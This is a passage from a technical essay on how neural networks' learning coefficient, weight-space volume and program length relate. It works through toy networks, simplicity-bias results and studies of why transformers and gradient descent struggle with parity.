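The experiments with Bayesian neural networks are more relevant to this question. Lim and colleagues approximated the posterior with a single bell-shaped distribution and compared accuracy on new images after 50 passes through the training data.

| Data and network | Standard | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer fully connected | 56.4% | 57.1% |
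| CIFAR-10, 16-layer fully connected | 13.5% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-layer residual | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer residual | 75.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20-layer residual with batch normalisation | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20-layer residual with layer normalisation | 50.0% | 51.2% |

Removing the symmetries did no visible harm, and it allowed the 16-layer network to train normally. With the symmetries, that network failed to train, and its 13.5% accuracy was close to guessing because CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Lim and colleagues also report that asymmetric networks can overfit less, although they can take longer to train.

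These results count against the idea that permutation and rescaling symmetries are needed for good predictions. They are weaker evidence about why the asymmetric networks did better. A single bell-shaped distribution can cover only one of the many copies that permutations create, so removing the copies makes the approximation easier whether or not the learned functions are simpler. Nobody measured λ or any form of program length in these experiments.

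Lim and colleagues trained a network to predict a classifier's accuracy from a plain list of its weights. It explained 33% of the variation in accuracy for standard residual networks and 59% for W-asymmetric ones. Methods that already ignored permutations also did better on W-asymmetric networks, but by a much smaller margin. So one effect of the symmetries is to make a network's function harder to read directly from its weights.

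Even so, the W-asymmetric design does not isolate the effect of generic symmetries, because its fixed weights also restrict the freedom of unused units. A network can switch off a unit through its outgoing weights only by setting all of them to zero. If two adjacent layers are equally wide and three weights into each unit are fixed, each unit in the earlier layer has three fixed outgoing weights on average, and only about 5% of units have none. Most units can then be switched off only by incoming weights and biases that keep them from firing. In the 100-unit network, the freedom of unused units gave functions with few units their lower λ. A cleaner comparison would remove rescaling and permutation but leave every outgoing weight free to reach zero, then estimate λ for the same functions with and without the symmetries.

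## Can a complex function sit at a highly degenerate point?

In the 100-unit network, functions that used few units had a low λ, and such functions are often simple. But a point can also be degenerate for reasons unrelated to how simple its function is. The following network, our own example, has only two weights, u and v:

f(x) = u·(u² + (1−v)²) + v·h(x)

The formula contains a fixed function h. Suppose the inputs are 20-bit strings, and every string in the training data begins with 0. On those strings h outputs 0, which is also the best prediction. For each of the 524,288 strings that begin with 1, a coin toss decides whether h outputs 0 or 1. The shortest program for h is then almost certainly about half a million bits long.

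Setting u = 0 and v = 0 gives the zero function, which has a very short program. Setting u = 0 and v = 1 gives h. Both fit the training data perfectly. The term with h vanishes on every training input, so with squared error the excess loss is

E = u²·(u² + (1−v)²)²

Near the zero function, (1−v)² is close to 1, so E behaves like u² and λ = 1/2. Near h, let s = 1−v, so that E = u²(u² + s²)². If we shrink u and s by the same factor t, E shrinks by t⁶ and areas shrink by t². The area where E is below ε is therefore proportional to ε^(2/6), and λ = 1/3. (This region has thin arms along the line u = 0, but their area is finite, so m = 1.)

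The more complex function, h, is therefore more degenerate, and the ratio of its posterior weight to the zero function's grows as n^(1/2 − 1/3) = n^(1/6), which is 10 for a million data points. To include the constants, suppose u is uniform between −1 and 1, v is uniform between −0.5 and 1.5, and the data multiply the prior by e^(−nE). If we round the outputs to 0 or 1, weights with v above 0.5 compute h and the others compute the zero function. Integrating the posterior gives h about 6 times the weight of the zero function after 1,000 data points and about 25 times after a million. The calculation doesn't involve K(h), so any other set of coin tosses gives the same result.

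The two functions can both have zero excess loss only because the training data never include an input on which they differ. To avoid this limitation, we can compare two different targets, with data that cover every input. Take the network f(x) = (1 + b³)·h(x). If the data come from h, the solution is b = 0, where E is proportional to b⁶ and λ = 1/6. If the data come from the zero function, the solution is b = −1, where λ = 1/2. Replacing the cube with the 101st power lowers λ for h to 1/202 and leaves λ for the zero function at 1/2.

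### Where the complexity went

Running either network requires the table for h. The half a million bits are in the architecture, and the weights only determine how much of h to use. The earlier bound relating volume to program length accounts for this.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive this bound for any computable map with finitely many inputs. For a neural network, the map's inputs are the settings of the weights, stored to finite precision, and its outputs are functions. A program that contains the architecture can go through every setting, work out which function each one computes, and list the functions in order of their share P of the settings. The shares add up to 1, so at most 1/P functions can have a share of P or more. A function with share P is therefore among the first 1/P on the list, and its position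 takes about log₂(1/P) bits to write down. This gives the *coding bound*:

K(f) ≤ K(map) + log₂(1/P) + constant

K(map) is the length of the shortest description of the parameter-function map, including the number of weights and their precision. Dingle and colleagues use a slightly more careful code that also marks where the position ends.

The bound also limits P, which is at most 2^(K(map) − K(f)) up to a constant factor. A complex function can therefore have a large share of the volume only if the map is complex too. Suppose an ordinary network with 20 input bits takes 10,000 bits to describe. A function whose shortest program is 524,288 bits long can then have a share of at most about 2^(−514,000). In the two-weight network, by contrast, K(map) is at least about as large as K(h), so the bound allows h any share.

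Dingle, Camargo and Louis tested a complex map. They multiplied 32-bit strings by a 32 × 32 matrix whose entries were randomly 1 or −1, then replaced each negative result with 0 and every other result with 1. The map was strongly biased, with more than half of the inputs mapping to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. But the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The matrix contains 1,024 random bits, far more than the 32 bits of any output, so it can favour complex outputs.

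They then used matrices in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole matrix. Across 25,000 such matrices, the bias towards simple outputs appeared only when the first row was simple. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* requires a simple map for the same reason, since a complex map could affect the output more than its inputs do.

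The maps of ordinary networks easily meet this requirement. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* argues that the description length of a reasonable architecture grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits. The table for a typical yes-or-no function doubles in length with each extra input bit. Fixed random weights, such as those in W-asymmetric networks, count towards K(map), but they add little if a short program with a short seed generates them.

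### Why the bound does not limit λ

The coding bound concerns the volume at a particular tolerance. By the volume law, specifying a solution to within ε takes about λ·log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant. With λ = 5, the part that depends on λ is about 100 bits at ε = 10^(−6) and about 1,000 bits at ε = 10^(−60). The number of bits grows without limit as ε goes to zero, which is the limit in which λ describes the volume, but K(f) stays the same. Once the number of bits exceeds K(f), the bound is true whatever the function is, so it is uninformative.

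A complex function can therefore have a low λ even if the architecture is simple. For example, a network can have 1,000 possible inputs and one weight for each, with output g(w_i) on the i-th input. The function g(w) = 3w² − 2w³ rises from 0 to 1 as w goes from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. Near w = 0 its error is about 3w², so the loss rises as w⁴ and the weight contributes 1/4 to λ. The same is true near w = 1. The total λ is 250 for every table of 1,000 zeros and ones, whether it is all zeros or a record of coin tosses.

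We can make g flatter by using a polynomial that has a short program and whose error grows as the 1,000th power of the distance from either end. Each weight then contributes 1/2,000 to λ, so λ is only 1/2 for every table. A single ordinary weight gives the same λ, although the shortest program for almost every table is about 1,000 bits long.

The volume still satisfies the coding bound. Changing w_i to 1 − w_i switches the i-th output between 0 and 1, so by symmetry all 2^1,000 tables have equal shares of the weight space, each at most 2^(−1,000). At a tolerance of one in a million, specifying a table therefore takes at least 1,000 bits, and λ·log₂(1/ε) accounts for only 10 of them. Nearly all the information about the table is in the constant c, which λ does not measure.

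### An error bound with a finite tolerance

Lucius Bushnaq avoids the limit in Goodfire AI's *From SLT to AIT* (2025), which derives an error bound for Bayesian learning with any amount of data. (Goodfire AI is a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.) His learner starts with a uniform prior over a bounded region of weights and predicts a series of yes-or-no labels. For any reference setting w* of the weights and any tolerance ε, the learner's total expected error over n labels, in bits, is at most

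error of w* + n·ε + C(w*, ε)

Here C is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the whole region's volume to the volume of the weight settings that match w*. A setting matches if its log probabilities are within ε of those of w* on every possible input.

The proof uses the fact that the learner's predictions average over all weight settings. The matching settings make up a fraction 2^(−C) of the prior, so counting only their contribution adds C bits to the bound on the learner's total loss. Each matching setting loses at most ε bits more per label than w*.

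The two-part code involved the same trade-off, but singular learning theory ties ε to 1/n because it studies large n. As n grows, a fixed ε would eventually add more than λ log n to the code length. Bushnaq leaves ε free, so the best ε can be quite coarse when n is small. C also contains everything the λ log n term leaves out, including the constant c.

Bushnaq does not assume the inputs come from one distribution, so his bound also covers inputs unlike the training data. The tradeoff is that a matching setting must agree with w* on every input, while λ depends on the average loss over the training distribution.

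To check whether this stricter requirement changes the ranking in the two-weight network, suppose the output must be within δ of the reference on every input, including those where h is 1. Near the zero function, both u and v must be within about δ of zero, which leaves an area proportional to δ². Near h, v must be within about δ of 1, but u only has to be within about δ^(1/3) of zero, which leaves an area proportional to δ^(4/3). If δ = 0.001 and we ignore the constants, specifying the zero function takes about 20 bits and specifying h takes about 13.

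So h still scores lower on Bushnaq's measure. Like λ, this measure takes the architecture as given, and only K(map) includes the half a million bits. His error bound still holds. If the zero function turns out to be right on new inputs, a learner that favoured h makes some errors, but their total stays small because the network has only two weights to correct.

Bushnaq leaves open whether C usually grows in proportion to log(1/ε) as ε shrinks, and whether the samplers that estimate λ could also estimate C. He expects the coefficient of log(1/ε) to be larger than λ, because predicting well everywhere is harder than predicting well on the training distribution. In our example, if we measure the tolerance by δ², the coefficient is 1 for the zero function and 2/3 for h, which is twice λ in both cases.

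### Measuring the volume of simple functions

The coding bound implies that complex functions must be rare in a simple architecture, but how common the simple ones are has to be measured. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* measured this in a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a yes-or-no output. The network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions.

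The experimenters drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function made up about 1/(89r) of the samples, so the most common one made up about 1%. If this pattern holds for all 2^128 functions, their frequencies differ by a factor of up to about 10^39. That factor is an extrapolation, because ten billion samples cannot measure frequencies much smaller than 10^(−10).

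These experiments rounded the network's output to yes or no. A small enough change to the weights usually leaves every rounded answer unchanged, so each sampled function fills a region of positive volume. This volume does not shrink as the tolerance shrinks, so the exponent λ is zero for all of these functions. The experiments therefore measure volume but cannot show whether simple functions have a lower λ under the smooth losses used in training.

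In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions to study its effect. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units and drew the weights from a normal distribution whose width σ ranged from 1 to 8. The bias weakens when σ is large, although σ makes little difference in networks with ReLU units. For each width, they drew 100 million settings of the weights and measured each function's complexity by how much a compression method shortened its 128-bit table of outputs.

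Their explanation depends on how the number of functions grows with complexity. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. They measured roughly this for σ = 1. If the bias were slightly weaker, with a probability of 2^(−0.9K) for each function, the functions with K = 120 would together be about 1,000 times as probable as those with K = 20.

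With σ = 8, random networks mostly computed complex functions because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. Mingard and colleagues estimate that each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function.

They then trained networks on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other half. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 made many more errors than those with σ = 1, while on very complex targets both did badly. They could predict fairly well how complex the learned functions would be by multiplying the measured prior by the probability that functions of each complexity fit the training data. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets, networks with a larger σ also predicted worse, and random networks computed more complex functions on MNIST images. There they had to use a different measure of complexity and could not calculate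 the full prediction.

This is better evidence than a correlation in a single kind of network, because the experiment changed the bias and observed the effect. It is also evidence that volume in particular matters, because neither λ nor the coding bound predicts the difference between the two priors. At any given weights, λ is the same for σ = 1 and σ = 8, since it depends on the loss and not on how the prior spreads over the weights. The coding bound barely changes, because a different value of σ adds only a few bits to the description of the map and the prior.

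### Simple functions can be rare

The coding bound gives only an upper limit on a function's share, but for a universal machine that runs random programs, there is also a lower limit. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, and a function has a 30-bit program that ignores whatever follows it. The remaining 970 bits can take any values, so at least 2^970 of the 2^1,000 programs compute the function, a share of at least 2^(−30). Bushnaq uses this argument to show that unused program bits are a kind of degeneracy. A neural network need not have a comparable number of spare settings for every simple function.

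Changing g in the table network to g(w) = 1 − w³ shows how far the two limits can differ. An output of 1 requires w = 0, where the loss rises as w⁶ and λ = 1/6. An output of 0 requires w = 1, where λ = 1/2. If the weights are uniform between −2 and 2 and each output has to be correct to within 0.01, a 1 takes 3.2 bits to specify and a 0 takes 9.2.

| Table of 1,000 outputs | Shortest program | λ | Bits to specify |
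|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | very short | 167 | 3,200 |
| Coin tosses, half of them ones | about 1,000 bits | 333 | 6,200 |
| All zeros | very short | 500 | 9,200 |

The architecture has a very short description, but the coin-toss table has a lower λ than the all-zeros table and about 2^3,000 times its volume. Like the polynomials in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, this network favors some simple functions over others because of its specific formula. The coding bound holds in every row.

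Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, found similar cases in systems they had not designed to produce them. In one, a standard model of how short RNA molecules fold, they folded all roughly one billion sequences of 15 units and obtained 346 structures. Two of these had the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, but one was about 560 times as common as the other. The rare structure has several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form, so only specially ordered sequences can produce it.

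They also showed that if an output's probability is 2^D times smaller than the coding bound, all of its inputs must be at least D bits simpler than typical inputs, up to a constant. This is because one can describe an input by naming its output and then giving the input's position among all the inputs with that output. For example, suppose inputs are 24-bit strings and an output with K = 10 comes from only 16 of them. The coding bound would allow it up to 2^14 inputs, 2^10 times as many as it has, so D = 10. Naming the output takes 10 bits and giving the position takes 4, so each of these inputs has a description of about 14 bits, which is 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

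Few inputs are that simple, so random inputs seldom produce such outputs. Outputs whose probability is at least D bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−D), again up to a constant factor. For D = 10, this is about one in 500. So most random settings of the weights compute functions whose probability is fairly close to the bound, although many simple functions can still fall far below it. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) calls such low-probability functions a weakness in the bound's predictive power, because their complexity does not show how rare they are.

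In a supplement to the 2019 preprint of their paper, Dingle and colleagues suggest that the map is bad at generating these outputs. One of their examples is a machine with five internal states that reads 30 bits and writes 30 bits. It rarely writes 15 zeros followed by 15 ones, because it would have to count to 15 before switching. A program for a universal machine can count easily, so the string has low K.

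Another of their examples is a *perceptron*, a single unit that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They compare two functions of seven input bits, each of which outputs 1 on exactly two inputs. These are 1000000 and 0100000 for the first function, and 1000000 and 0111111 for the second. They say that the second function is much less probable, but a perceptron cannot compute either one, even though both have very short programs. To compute the first function, the weighted sums for 1000000 and 0100000 would both have to exceed the threshold, while neither of the sums for 0000000 and 1100000 could. This is impossible because the two pairs of inputs add up to the same values in every bit position, so their weighted sums have the same total. The same argument rules out the second function, with 0000000 and 1111111 as the other pair.

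## Can a short program sit at a point with little volume?

The perceptron is an extreme case, because no setting of its weights computes those two functions. Larger networks can compute them, but the weights that compute a function with a short program may still fill very little of the weight space. The best-studied example is *parity*, which tests whether an odd number of chosen input bits are 1.

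A very short program can compute the parity of all the input bits. It starts with the answer 0, reads the bits in turn, and flips the answer at every 1. For the parity of a chosen subset of the d input bits, the program also needs d more bits to mark the subset. With d = 20, the program is a few lines of code plus 20 bits, while a typical function of 20 bits needs about 2^20, or a million, bits. The coding bound therefore allows parity to occupy a large share of the weight space, but does not guarantee that it does.

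### Sensitivity and steepness

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, relate the shape of the loss to how strongly a function depends on individual input bits. The *sensitivity* of a function at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. The *average sensitivity* is its mean over all inputs of length n.

Parity has average sensitivity n, the highest possible, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The function that copies the first bit has average sensitivity 1. Majority, which says whether more than half of the bits are 1, has an average sensitivity proportional to √n, or about 8 for 101 bits. A function whose answers are all decided by coin tosses has an average sensitivity of about n/2. Parity has a short program but is about twice as sensitive as a typical function without one, so average sensitivity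 is not a proxy for program length.

Transformers have difficulty with sensitive functions because an attention head averages over the input. In a long input of n bits, one bit usually changes the average by only about 1/n. *Layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the activations at each position to a standard size, can amplify this change, but it amplifies strongly only if the activations were nearly equal before rescaling. A small random change to the weights usually makes them less equal, which reduces the amplification and makes the network less sensitive.

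Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem. Take a transformer that computes a function with outputs 1 and −1, and move its weights a small distance ρ in a random direction. If the inputs are long enough, the mean squared change in the output is at least about

average sensitivity / n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the layers get wider. The theorem requires the width to be more than 12 times the number of layers. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is also the error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority and the first bit it falls to zero as n grows, so the theorem does not require their solutions to be steep.

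To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. They kept the runs that learned the function, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights, and measured sharpness as the squared change in the output. The table gives the slope of a line fitted to sharpness against input length.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Rise in sharpness per extra bit |
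|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 0.050 |
| Majority | about √n | 0.0018 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.000064 |
| Mean of the bits | 1/n | no significant rise |

The slope for parity is about 28 times the slope for majority. At 30 bits, the sharpness of the parity solutions was already close to the theorem's limit of 1.

In a second experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs to random ten-bit functions, then had the networks label all 1,024. The functions the networks produced were less sensitive than the true ones. Hahn and Rofin then trained new networks on the complete tables of both the true and the produced functions. The less sensitive tables led to flatter solutions, so the link between sensitivity and steepness extends beyond parity.

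Sharpness also depends on how the network divides up the computation. When a transformer output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, its sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits. Each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. These intermediate steps don't change the function or its shortest program, so program length cannot explain the difference.

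Parity has a short program even in RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. The program works for inputs of any length.

### What later work changed

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study volume directly in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They look for weights that give the correct answer at every input length n, with confidence that never falls below a fixed minimum. If layer normalisation includes the small positive constant that practical implementations add to avoid division by zero, no such weights exist for any non-constant function. This is because the influence of a single input bit shrinks in proportion to 1/n and eventually becomes too small to change a confident answer.

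They prove that, without that constant, almost every setting of the weights has some inputs of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length. Flipping any single bit of such an input doesn't change the answer. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it at all large lengths have zero volume.

But the function that copies the first bit has none either, because flipping the first bit always changes its answer. It too has zero volume, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. The same is true of the parity of any fixed number of bits. The result therefore does not separate parity from some of the easiest functions to learn. In the experiments, all the transformers trained on 100-bit inputs learned the first bit and majority perfectly, while those trained on parity did not reach the correct sensitivities.

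Kövér and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that the result may apply only to inputs longer than those used in practice. For a two-layer transformer of width 128, their theorem gives at least N^26.75 inputs of sensitivity zero at length N. This exceeds the total number of inputs, 2^N, until N reaches about 206, so the bound cannot hold for shorter inputs.

They also show that counting functions does not fully explain the bias towards low sensitivity. A function chosen by coin tosses has an input with sensitivity zero only about 63% of the time, while a random transformer has one with probability 1 at large input lengths.

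As Kövér and colleagues point out, a Bayesian posterior gives no probability to a set of weights with zero volume. But real data have a maximum length. If a network computes parity at a fixed length with some margin, and its output varies continuously with its weights, then nearby weights also compute parity. The set of such weights therefore has positive volume, and the remaining question is how large that volume is.

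Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, build a transformer by hand, without layer normalisation, for functions that are sums of parities. Its total steepness over all the weights grows at most in proportion to the number of parities times the cube of the number of bits in each. For the parity of all n bits, doubling n therefore raises this upper limit eightfold. In tests on parities of up to five bits, trained networks were about 100 times flatter than the hand-built ones.

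Lintilhac and Shaikh also derive upper bounds on the error for parity, which grow linearly with length if the network writes down intermediate answers and exponentially if it does not. This agrees with the earlier experiment on intermediate answers, but the one-step method's actual error could be lower than its bound.

Transformers can also compute parity without the amplification that Hahn and Rofin analysed. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) give a four-layer construction with no layer normalisation. Its position signals depend on a bit's position but not on the input's length, and they can grow at most polynomially with position. The steepness theorem instead assumes layer normalisation and bounded position signals. The construction shows that such a transformer exists, but does not establish how steep the loss is around it.

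Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length, because the average sensitivity of such a network grows only slightly faster than √n. Parity therefore has a short program but no solution in that architecture, although two layers are enough to compute it.

Other short programs share parity's problem. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that sensitivity also grows linearly with length for multiplication and for finding a median. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites earlier evidence that, for functions whose inputs are not bits, lower sensitivity goes with flatter solutions.

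### Sharp solutions can be degenerate

Hahn and Rofin write that sensitive transformers "inhabit isolated points in parameter space". Neither "isolated" in this sense nor "sharp" implies that parity solutions are nondegenerate and so have a high λ.

A transformer's solutions are never isolated points. An attention head compares vectors called keys and queries. If we multiply its keys by an invertible matrix and its queries by a matrix that cancels the effect, the head's output stays the same. Hahn and Rofin's networks have width 128 and two heads per layer, so in the usual layout each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 directions in which its weights can change this way. This is true whether the network computes parity or majority.

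The theorem is about random directions, and a random step almost always has some component along the steep ones. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, of which 990 don't affect the loss, and the excess loss is 10⁶ times the sum of the squares of the other ten. On average, a random step of length 0.01 raises the loss by 1. In a second network, the excess loss is the sum of the squares of all 1,000 weights, and the same step raises it by only 0.0001. The first solution is 10,000 times sharper, but its λ is 5, while the second one's is 500.

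The theorem and λ also use different limits. Hahn and Rofin let the inputs get longer while the size of the step stays fixed, and only then shrink the step. For λ, the data distribution, including input lengths, stays fixed while the tolerance shrinks. A loss that gets steeper with every extra bit can therefore have the same λ at every length.

Steepness still reduces the volume, but only through the constant in the volume law. Making a quadratic loss 10⁶ times steeper in one direction shortens the interval of good weights by a factor of 1,000, so specifying a point in that interval takes about 10 more bits. If 30 directions become this steep, the solution takes about 300 more bits to specify, while λ remains 15.

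A penalty of 300 bits is large. With λ = 15 and a million data points, the λ log₂ n term is also about 300 bits, so the steepness would double the total penalty on the solution. A Bayesian learner could therefore strongly disfavour parity because of the constant in the volume law, even if parity had the same λ as competing solutions.

The upper limit from the hand-built transformer suggests how fast this penalty could grow. If doubling the input length makes each steep direction eight times steeper, the penalty grows by log₂(8)/2 = 1.5 bits per steep direction. The total penalty could still be large if longer inputs also make more directions steep.

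### Parity of two bits

The smallest case is *exclusive-or*, the parity of two bits, and its λ can be calculated exactly. A network has one error for each of the four possible inputs, and with squared error, E is the average of the squares of these errors.

Suppose the derivatives of the four errors with respect to the weights are linearly independent at a solution. We can then use the errors as four of the coordinates on weight space. E is a sum of four squares in these coordinates and does not depend on the others, so λ = 4/2 = 2 and m = 1. A network with 10,000 weights has 9,996 free directions, but λ is still 2. The same argument works for all sixteen functions of two bits.

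Differences in λ can therefore appear only at special points, where the derivatives are dependent. Our own example is the network

f(x) = p + q·x₁ + r·x₂ + a·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − t)

with t between 1 and 3. If t is below 2, the ReLU unit fires only when both bits are 1, and it then adds a·(2−t) to the output. For exclusive-or, the solution is p = 0, q = r = 1 and a·(2−t) = −2. For "and", which outputs 1 only when both bits are 1, it is p = q = r = 0 and a·(2−t) = 1. The four derivatives are independent in both cases, so λ = 2.

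The zero function has solutions with λ = 2 as well, but it doesn't need the ReLU unit. If t is above 2, the unit never fires, and a and t can both vary freely. Only p, q and r must take specific values, so λ = 3/2. The same is true of the other five functions that depend on at most one bit.

We can also compare the volumes at a small tolerance if p, q, r and a are uniform between −4 and 4 and t is uniform between 1 and 3.

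| Functions of two bits | Lowest λ | Volume relative to exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 6 that depend on at most one bit | 3/2 | grows as the tolerance shrinks |
| 8 with one output different from the other three, such as "and" | 2 | 2 |
| Exclusive-or and its negation | 2 | 1 |

Exclusive-or has half the volume of "and", which is a penalty of one bit. It needs a larger correction from the ReLU unit, and fewer pairs of a and t provide that correction. This is a small example of a penalty that comes from the constant, since λ is the same for both functions.

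### Parity of many bits

A function of d bits has 2^d possible inputs. If a network has enough weights to make the derivatives of the errors on all 2^d inputs independent at a point, λ there is 2^(d−1) whatever function the network computes, including parity. With 30 bits, that would take about a billion weights, far more than Hahn and Rofin's networks had. In smaller networks, the λ of parity could differ from that of other functions.

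To see how, consider another network of our own, which reads only the number s of ones in its input and computes

f = p + q·s + a₁·max(0, s − t₁) + a₂·max(0, s − t₂) + …

Suppose the input has 1,023 bits, so s runs from 0 to 1,023, and every value of s is equally common in the data. Suppose also that the network has at least 2,046 ReLU units, two for each gap between neighbouring values of s. Two units with thresholds in the same gap can move the output from one level to another within that gap.

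The starting line, p + q·s, contributes 1 to λ. Each value of s where the graph of the outputs bends contributes another 1/2, because the size of the bend has to be right. A graph of zeros and ones is straight at s only if the output at s equals the outputs at both neighbouring values. Where the graph is straight, the network needs no unit nearby, and unused units can have thresholds above 1,023 so that they never fire.

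Majority bends only at s = 511 and s = 512. Parity alternates between 0 and 1, so it bends at all 1,022 values of s between the two ends. If a coin toss decides the output for each s, about three quarters of these values have a bend.

| Function | Shortest program | Lowest λ |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | very short | 1 |
| Majority | very short | 2 |
| A coin toss for each value of s | about 1,000 bits | about 384 |
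| Parity | very short | 512 |

Here the penalty for parity is in λ itself. After a million data points, the λ log n term is about 10,000 bits larger for parity than for majority, and about 2,500 bits larger than for the coin tosses, whose program is much longer. These values don't carry over to transformers, which are far more complex than a network that reads only the number of ones. They show only that a short program can have a higher λ than a long one when the architecture can implement it only by combining many separate parts.

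This high λ does not make parity strictly nondegenerate. For that, the loss would have to rise quadratically in every direction, which is the classical case where λ is half the number of weights.

With squared error, a perfect solution is strictly nondegenerate only if the derivatives of the errors with respect to the weights are linearly independent. This requires that the network have no more weights than distinct inputs, no symmetry that lets the weights change continuously without changing the output, and no unused units with free weights. A transformer with ordinary keys and queries has such a symmetry whatever it computes, so its perfect solutions are never strictly nondegenerate.

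Small changes to our two examples satisfy all three conditions. If we fix t at 1.5 in the two-bit network, four weights remain, and exclusive-or is strictly nondegenerate with λ = 2. If we give the other network 1,022 units with thresholds fixed at 1, 2, 3 and so on, it has 1,024 weights, and parity has λ = 512. But in each network, every other function it can compute then has the same λ as parity, including the zero function. Parity is strictly nondegenerate here because the networks can no longer switch units off, not because of any special property of parity.

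A weaker condition allows for symmetries. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves for networks with polynomial units that, at suitably well-behaved points, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetries. Parity could be nondegenerate in this sense in a network with no spare units. Spare units change the count again, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper limits on λ that depend on how many hidden units the network has and how many the true function needs.

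The studies of parity in transformers described above measure sensitivity, steepness or volume, but none gives a value of λ. We can't work λ out from the sharpness measurements either, because they use a single noise level and λ depends on how the loss changes as the tolerance shrinks.

The usual sampling estimate of λ would also need care, because it undercounts directions in which the loss rises gently. With the settings from the Pythia experiments, a perfect sampler would give about 15 for 30 directions of steepness 10⁶ but only 2.5 for 30 directions of steepness 1, although λ is 15 in both cases. A high estimate for parity could therefore come entirely from its steepness.

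## Can training reach a short program?

Whether a network can learn a function involves three questions. Does some setting of the weights compute it? Do such settings have enough volume for a Bayesian learner to favour them? Does gradient descent, which takes small steps from a random start, reach one? For parity, these questions have different answers. K(f) and λ bear on the first two at most, because neither depends on where training starts or which way the gradient points. A low K(f) means that a short program exists, though the architecture may be unable to implement it, and λ describes the volume around a known solution.

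### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to output the parity of a fixed, randomly chosen subset of its d input bits. The network had a hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to compute the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than chance.

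Parities over different subsets of bits are uncorrelated, meaning that any two agree on exactly half of all inputs. A network that has found nine of ten relevant bits and outputs their parity is therefore right half the time, no better than guessing. The majority of 11 bits, however, agrees with any one of those bits on 62% of inputs, so a network that has found a single relevant bit already has a lower loss than one that has found none.

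Now write the outputs as 1 and −1, and let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the target. With squared error, the gradient of the loss is, up to a constant factor, the average over inputs of

(p(x) − h(x)) · ∇p(x)

where ∇p(x) describes how the output responds to each weight. The target affects this average only through its correlation with ∇p. There are 2^d parities, all uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of a fixed function's correlations with all of them add up to that function's mean square. If G² is the mean squared length of ∇p, each parity gets an average share of G²/2^d. This gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove:

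variance of the gradient over targets ≤ G²/2^d

For d = 30, the factor 2^(−30) is about one in a billion. The gradient typically changes from one target to another by the square root of the variance, which is at most about G/33,000. A gradient estimated from B examples has a random error of roughly G/√B, so reducing the error to that size takes about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs.

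The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network does not remove the problem. But the bound does not apply to a single parity that the designer knows in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits, and that the difficulty comes from choosing the subset of bits at random.

The bound on the gradient does not depend on program length either. Suppose a function r assigns 1 or −1 to each input by coin toss. If every parity is multiplied by r, the products are still uncorrelated with one another because r² = 1, so the bound is the same. Yet the shortest program for each product is almost certainly about 2^d bits long, far longer than the program for any parity.

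### Learners that see only averages

A *statistical-query* learner submits a function of the input and the label and receives its average over the data distribution, to within some tolerance τ, rather than seeing individual examples. Gradient descent with imprecise gradients works in much the same way. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that each query can have a noticeable correlation with only about 1/τ² of the parities. With τ = 0.01, one query tests about 10,000 parities, so covering all subsets of d input bits takes about 100,000 queries for d = 30 and about 10^14 for d = 60. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that a learner of this kind needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

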